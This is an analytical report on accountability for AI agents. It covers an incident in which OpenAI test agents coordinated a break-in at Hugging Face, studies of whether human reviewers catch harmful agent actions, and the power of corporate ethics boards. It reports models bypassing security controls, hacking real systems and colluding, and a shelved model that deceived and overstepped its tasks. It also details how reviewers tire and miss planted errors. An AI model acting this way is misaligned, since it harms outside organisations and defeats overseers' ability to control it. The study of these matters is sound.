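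The investigations may also grow beyond the original attack. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend. In some of these cases, a model had bypassed another organisation's security controls. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

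### Consequences so far

OpenAI has faced some consequences, most of which it imposed on itself. It stopped using the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and it had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. These steps correspond to Kun's final stage of accountability, updating the system. They are a real setback for a company racing its competitors, but OpenAI decided how long the pause would last and when it had done enough.

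OpenAI's report attributes the delay to weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings. It doesn't blame the on-call staff of 27 June, who were closest to the failure and would have been an obvious moral crumple zone. This seems fairer to junior employees, who may have followed the procedures they had. But no one can question a process, and the public still doesn't know who decided how the on-call team worked, which monitors to leave off and when to restart the tests, or why they made those decisions.

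In a related dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed being OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the review. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken company policy. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

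Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, even from reviewers it has invited. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees will probably be more careful about what they share with reviewers in future. Outside reviewers who can't compel anyone to speak depend heavily on employees who answer their questions.

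### What each position can claim

People who believe in a responsibility gap can point to the scale of the events. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They divided up the work and persuaded one another to continue. No employee told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". It would be hard to blame any one person for what a particular agent did on 11 July.

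Those who deny the gap have a better case here because they can point to earlier decisions. OpenAI chose to run the tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that, in the same kind of test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. By 27 June, its staff knew that agents were getting around the limits it had set. They could have seen that another run was risky without predicting which company the agents would attack. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, the question is whether it was reasonable to continue, and OpenAI can be asked to answer it.

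Supporters of self-governance can fairly say that OpenAI told the public much that it could have withheld. Its report contains the most damaging facts in the case, including the alert its staff received and the advice not to stop. A company interested only in appearances would probably not have published the entry for 27 June. OpenAI also let METR return for more data, and METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming.

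Even so, critics can object that OpenAI decided who would investigate, which weeks they would study and which questions they would leave out. It chose outsiders with real expertise and gave them unusual access, but did not let them examine its own decisions. Its candour is therefore hard to check, because OpenAI itself supplied the timeline, the explanation for the delays and the assurance that new monitoring would have worked. Critics can also cite the missed warnings as a failure of prevention, since OpenAI's insiders had the knowledge that self-governance relies on and the tests still continued.

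Unlike METR, the attorneys general can use subpoenas to seek the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June, and to find out who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had been told.

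## Can a human overseer catch what an agent does wrong?

In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw an alert about the agents and let the test run continue. Most people who review an agent's work get no alert. They have to spot the bad action themselves in a stream of proposed actions that are nearly all harmless.

Whether an overseer can catch an agent's mistakes affects who should answer for the harm. If a careful reviewer would have caught a mistake, a company can fairly ask the person who approved it why they did. But if hardly anyone would have caught it, a reviewer who takes the blame is only a moral crumple zone, and the people who designed the reviewer's job have more to explain.

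### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants but probably not an agent that cancels holidays. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

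- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

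None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, including hiring software. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

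Article 14 sets no target for the share of errors an overseer should catch. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and give them a stop button without any evidence that they would know when to use it.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell good machine advice from bad, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

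An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them. Officials with discretion can disagree with the system, but they often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Since people err in both directions, telling them to be more sceptical won't solve the problem. Many policies treat explanations as part of meaningful oversight, but explanations can increase people's trust in advice that is wrong.

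Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious concerns about errors and bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, as did the police chief, who acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The people who had chosen and supplied the tool could therefore present its failure as the officers' mistake.

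Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. The agency's leaders would then be accountable for a specific written justification.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. Green cites a study in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research also predates today's agents and concerns tools that produce a single score or match. Reviewing an agent may be easier in one respect, since a command to delete a database is easier to judge than a prediction about a defendant, but the reviewer may see hundreds of commands a day.

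### How the job wears reviewers down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe several problems that make one another worse. Two of the three work at Hugging Face.

One reason a human overseer may miss an agent's errors is that the agent can produce plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before an error gets through. A firm may therefore take a year without incidents as proof that its reviewers are effective, even though they have stopped reading the agent's output.

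Frequent requests for approval also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias makes a tired reviewer more likely to assume the agent is right. A reviewer is valuable mainly for catching what the agent missed, but even an alert one may be influenced by seeing the agent's proposal first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

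Reviewers lose skill over time. A travel clerk who used to handle every cancellation might remember that two regular customers share a surname. After a year of approving an agent's drafts, the clerk may have forgotten, and a new colleague may never have known. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. The failures left for them also tend to be rare and difficult.

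Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users could also make the agents worse. If a developer trains its models on users' approvals, and those users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write reassuring summaries that discourage close reading.

This is a position paper, and some of its claims have better support than others. For decades, researchers have documented automation bias and loss of skill in other kinds of automated work. For AI agents, much of the evidence comes from early studies and developers' own accounts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

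Mitchell and colleagues think the way people adapted to search engines is a weak guide to how they will adapt to agents, because people using a search engine judge results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while it is carrying out a long plan.

### How closely people supervise agents

Usage data offers some support for the view that human overseers can catch an agent's mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions in which users approve everything automatically roughly doubles with experience, to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for problems.

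That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people catch. People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude estimated these figures without access to customers' full systems, and a person can be involved without looking closely.

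Later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many users find the permission requests a nuisance. Users approve 97 percent of them and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers have to know which actions are bad.

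### Experiments with known errors

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

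The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, because hasty testers would also get through more requests.

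The results also allow a rough test of Ghanem's point about independence. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. Having the testers review what the automated check let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The testers also had no systems of their own to protect, so an engineer responsible for a company's customer database might read more carefully. But engineers would have to be several times better than the testers to close the gap.

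*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how people miss errors, through three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents used it for three everyday tasks. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting runs that failed for technical reasons or ran out of time. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and two side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

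The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, twelve people found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is worrying because the display was meant to help people check the agent's work.

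*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third experiment with similar results, a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that had no visible signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The paper also reports a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

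These findings matter for accountability as well as safety. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who had accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A travel clerk who approved the wrong cancellation could sincerely give a manager the same explanation, but it would say very little about how the mistake happened.

### What workload does to the number of missed errors

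When a reviewer's workload grows, the number of missed errors can grow much faster, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's requests are harmful. A reviewer who sees 20 requests a day and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones misses 0.02 a day, or one every 50 working days. A reviewer who sees 400 a day and catches 30 percent misses 2.8 a day. The second reviewer has 20 times the workload but misses 140 times as many harmful requests, because the share missed is also seven times as large.

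The table shows three other ways for a firm to handle 400 requests a day, also with invented figures. The figures are based on the assumptions that a reviewer with only 20 requests still catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, and that any unreviewed request goes ahead.

| Arrangement for 400 requests a day | Harmful requests a reviewer sees | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews all 400 | 4 | 2.8 |
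| Twenty people review 20 each | 4 | 0.4 |
| Software picks 20 for one person, including three of the four harmful ones | 3 | 1.3 |
| One person reviews 20 chosen at random | 0.2 | 3.82 |

Hiring 20 reviewers works best but may cost more than the agent saves. Using software to pick 20 requests for review works better than having one person review everything only if the software finds more than a third of the harmful requests. Random checks stop very few harmful requests on the day, but a firm can use them to estimate how often its agent goes wrong.

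Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored the same trade-off in a simulation, using 125 possible agent actions chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then got steadily worse. When that limit was 25 reviews, sending the reviewer 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when the reviewer had to check every action. Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real people do.

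Turan also had an AI model judge the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious one rated 45 as safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87. If human reviewers disagree anywhere near as much, a manager will often struggle to tell a careless approval from a defensible one.

A firm can't tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much human review the agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent. If a manager gives one clerk 400 requests a day to review without testing how many errors the clerk can catch, the manager is more accountable than the clerk for the errors that get through.

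### Better ways to use reviewers

Defenders of human oversight can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from badly designed jobs. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and most of their proposals are for improving oversight.

One proposal is to make the agent pause only before consequential steps. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible. If that held for a particular firm, an agent that took 400 actions a day would pause about three times a day. Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so these figures don't show that they reject the right plans. The method also depends on recognising an irreversible step in advance, and some steps look reversible but aren't. For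 example, someone who cancels a holiday may be unable to reinstate it because the airline has sold the seat.

Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding where people are needed: how reversible the action is, how serious the consequences are, how quickly someone must act, how easily anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker may be trying to manipulate the system.

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments with predictive tools in which this kind of prompt improved people's decisions. Because it takes time, it would suit a doctor checking a diagnosis better than a clerk reviewing hundreds of cancellations. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

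Training has a weaker record. Green reports that it can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work without AI address fatigue or loss of skill more directly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these measures based on research into human attention and automation, but they don't report a trial with people who review agents.

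Firms can also test their reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and re-examining a sample of past approvals. A reviewer who misses a planted error might get a break or more training. This would let a firm measure how often its reviewers catch errors, which Article 14 doesn't require. Such testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

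Anthropic has taken people out of most routine approvals. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and the software prompts a person to step in if it keeps blocking the agent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

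An automated check may prevent more harm than a tired reviewer, but it can't be held accountable for what it lets through. Ghanem thinks that even where machines do most of the checking, people should still decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results and stop it as a last resort. If auto mode approved a disastrous command, the firm using it would have to explain why it trusted the check, and Anthropic would have to explain how it tested the check.

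### The experiment nobody has run

Turan calls for a study that measures how quickly real reviewers tire. To settle the wider dispute, the study would have to follow reviewers in their normal jobs for months. Researchers could randomly assign them to see 20, 100 or 400 of an agent's requests a day, and plant harmless copies of dangerous requests among them. Within each group, some reviewers would work as usual, while others would rotate, receive training or have the agent pause for review only at irreversible steps. The researchers would record how many planted requests the reviewers caught, how many good requests they wrongly rejected, and whether they could explain their decisions afterwards. They would also run an automated check on the same requests to see how much the reviewers added.

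The planted errors would have to be rare, because reviewers who find one every hour will probably look harder than usual. At a rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who sees 20 requests a day would see about one planted error a week, so 100 reviewers would need ten weeks to see 1,000. The study would be long but practical for a large company that already uses agents. Anthropic's experiment has also shown how to run the test safely, by changing only the text that the reviewer sees.

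## Can an ethics board stop a product its company wants?

An ethics board can object to a whole product before anyone uses it, whereas a reviewer who approves an agent's actions one at a time catches only some of its mistakes.

Only a conflict with managers can show whether a board's objection makes a difference. If managers already want to hold a product back, the board's agreement shows little about its power. Few conflicts between boards and managers become public. The table compares five bodies at four companies.

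| Body | Formal power | Information | Who can dismiss members | What happened in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Advice only | None, because it never met | Google | Google dissolved it nine days after announcing it |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice only | Briefings from Axon | Axon | Axon followed its advice on face recognition, then went against it on armed drones |
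| OpenAI's nonprofit board (2023) | Could dismiss the chief executive | Mostly what managers told it | Only the board itself | It dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | Can halt a release | Briefings from managers; its chair can attend company board meetings | Probably the nonprofit's board | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
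| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (after the 2026 listing) | Appoints and removes four of seven directors | Advance notice of certain major transactions | Not fully public; trustees elect their successors | No conflict has become public |

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Eight outsiders were to meet four times that year and advise the company on questions such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April.

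Little prevented Google from dissolving the council. The company created and abolished it in under two weeks, and the members had no say in either decision. Critics sometimes cite the case as a company getting rid of its watchdog, but the council hadn't objected to anything, and the pressure to dissolve it came from Google's staff.

### Axon's board, in 2019 and in 2022

Axon's ethics board advised the company on artificial intelligence in policing. In June 2019 it published a report advising against face recognition on police body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell it on its cameras for the time being. The board had no veto, but it persuaded Axon to hold back a product that customers might well have bought. This was a fairly small sacrifice, though, since Axon had no such product on the market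 and had promised only to wait.

The second conflict concerned a drone carrying a Taser, the electric stun weapon that Axon makes. The board spent more than a year on a proposal to let a few police forces try one, and in spring 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a much bigger step than the trial the board had just rejected.

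Board members objected publicly. Smith paused the project on 5 June, but nine members resigned the next day because the company had ignored their vote and their process.

Axon did stop, so the board had some power. But its vote had not stopped the company, and Smith changed course only after public criticism from the board and others. Members can also put pressure on a company by resigning only once. Axon later set up a different advisory group without most of the people who had opposed it.

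The 2019 decision has since weakened too. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Smith described the test as early research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, criticised Axon for going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing. Axon had followed the board's advice for about six and a half years but was free to drop it at any time.

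### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

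An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the board was not refusing a product. The episode is still good evidence that a board's formal power is weak when employees and investors oppose its use. Nobody had the legal authority to overrule the directors, but the staff could leave, and the company would then lose much of its value. Employees had also been stronger than the board at Google. A board that rejects a valuable product may face the same opposition from employees, many of whom own shares.

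OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the company was about to release. Much of the evidence comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk claims that the company abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders (Piedmont Exedra). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

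Another witness, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it didn't need one. An expert on nonprofits quoted in The Mendocino Voice (2026) said that a board could not accept such conduct if it happened.

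These accounts came from Musk's side of the case, and Zilis works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. But the point about India is specific, and it describes a simple way for a company to get around a board without overruling it, which is to release the product before the board has seen it.

### The closing of OpenAI's safety teams

A board that meets a few times a year relies on employees to notice problems and report them. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. Later that year OpenAI disbanded the team that studied its readiness for highly capable AI, and Campbell, a member of that team, left.

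OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in the same month that its Superalignment team ended. At first the committee was hardly independent, since its members included Altman and five of the company's technical and security leaders. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* later found that only two of those five were still in the same or similar jobs, and quoted a former employee on how few safety-focused leaders had any power. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to The Decoder, the new committee and the full board could together delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

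The committee therefore became more independent of managers while OpenAI was losing people who might have told it what to worry about.

### The 2025 agreement with California

The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and it accepted conditions in return. The main ones on safety are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

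- The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
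- The Foundation must tell the Attorney General in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.
- A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Schuett and colleagues expected companies to resist this kind of binding power. OpenAI agreed to such power when it wanted something from two state governments. This power is also harder to remove than one a company grants in its own charter, because the Attorney General can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

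The agreement doesn't protect committee members from removal. The Foundation's board presumably chooses them, and for most of the following year every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board. The second appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says he will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

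When OpenAI and California announced their agreement, the news site CalMatters asked the company what would preserve the Foundation's independence. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The company and the Foundation were to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI has to show that contract to the Attorney General but had not published it by September 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model.

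### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune, 2025). Six months later he answered under oath as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him from the transcript as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

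Kolter's sworn testimony is the clearest evidence that a safety board at a leading AI company has delayed a product. A critic of OpenAI accepts it as a sign that the committee has used its power. But Kolter was describing his own committee's record, and the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed.

The absence of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A two-week wait for more test results and a six-month hold that let a competitor get ahead would both count as formal delays, but only the six-month hold would seriously test the committee's power.

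The committee also has limited means to find problems itself. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the committee's members are part-time, and it found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

The committee's written authority covers development as well as release, so it could probably have asked for changes to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, if anyone had told its members about the early warnings.

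### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic's outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has power over the company's board instead of its products. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that this legal form allows directors to balance profit against the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to supply some of that accountability.

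Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of the seven directors. The trust's four directors could outvote those three, but they would lose their majority if one of the four sided with management.

An empty seat could have a similar effect. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from company documents, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three others, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint. If the board had split evenly, the rules then in force would have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in most cases.

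Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors, which gives the company less control over them than Google or Axon had over their advisers. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, leaving a seat to fill (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with it.

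The trust is also badly placed to stop a particular product. Suppose Anthropic planned to release a model in two weeks and the trustees thought it dangerous. They could advise against the release and, if the managers disagreed, ask the directors they had appointed to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. Even then, the board might not have the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such a decision goes to the board.

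Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) say the prospectus also leaves Anthropic free to decide what counts as a public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, one of those experts, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. The trust has not disagreed publicly with the company so far, which could mean that it is working quietly or that it is doing very little.

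### When managers slow down by themselves

Both companies have recently held back valuable work, which may be the best answer to the critics. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

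The training pause that followed the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Astra came out in September, so the delay to its release was probably a matter of weeks. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the Foundation's board or its safety committee with any of these decisions.

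The second case looks more like a refusal. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), it showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The main improvement was supposed to be in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so a large part of the problem was the independence that was meant to be the model's selling point.

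The hold had a commercial cost. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It also planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, which may be why *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) called the hold a delay, while others called it a cancellation. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

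Nothing public shows that the Safety and Security Committee asked for the hold. Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI's safety staff found the problem and its managers accepted their judgement. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who expected it to object might have acted first. On the public evidence, though, the decision reflects well on OpenAI's management and internal tests, but is little evidence of how well its board works.

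The company also sets the standard its product must meet. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack nearby security systems when its assigned task was too hard. An earlier model had tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the hold on GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, more often than previous OpenAI models. The two sets of tests differed, and the model often seemed to detect the simulation. Even so, a committee that saw only OpenAI's results would have had a much more reassuring picture.

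Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

A six-week training delay is long for a company whose competitors release models every few weeks, although smaller-scale research continued. The safety benefit may be modest, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

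Amodei publicly argued for the delay, so the delay doesn't show whether the trust could have imposed one on an unwilling chief executive. The founders' votes may even have made it easier, because Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days and outside shareholders who disliked the delay could not realistically outvote them. The same votes would protect a founder who wanted to speed up, leaving the trust's four directors as the main check within the company.

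### Which features went with a refusal

Binding power was neither necessary nor sufficient for a board to prevail. Axon followed advice it could have ignored, while OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed the chief executive but could not prevent his return. Timing seems to have mattered more. Axon's board gave its advice before the company had a face recognition product to sell, and OpenAI's committee made its requests before a final review. At that stage, a company has spent less on a launch and made fewer promises to customers, so it can agree without losing much.

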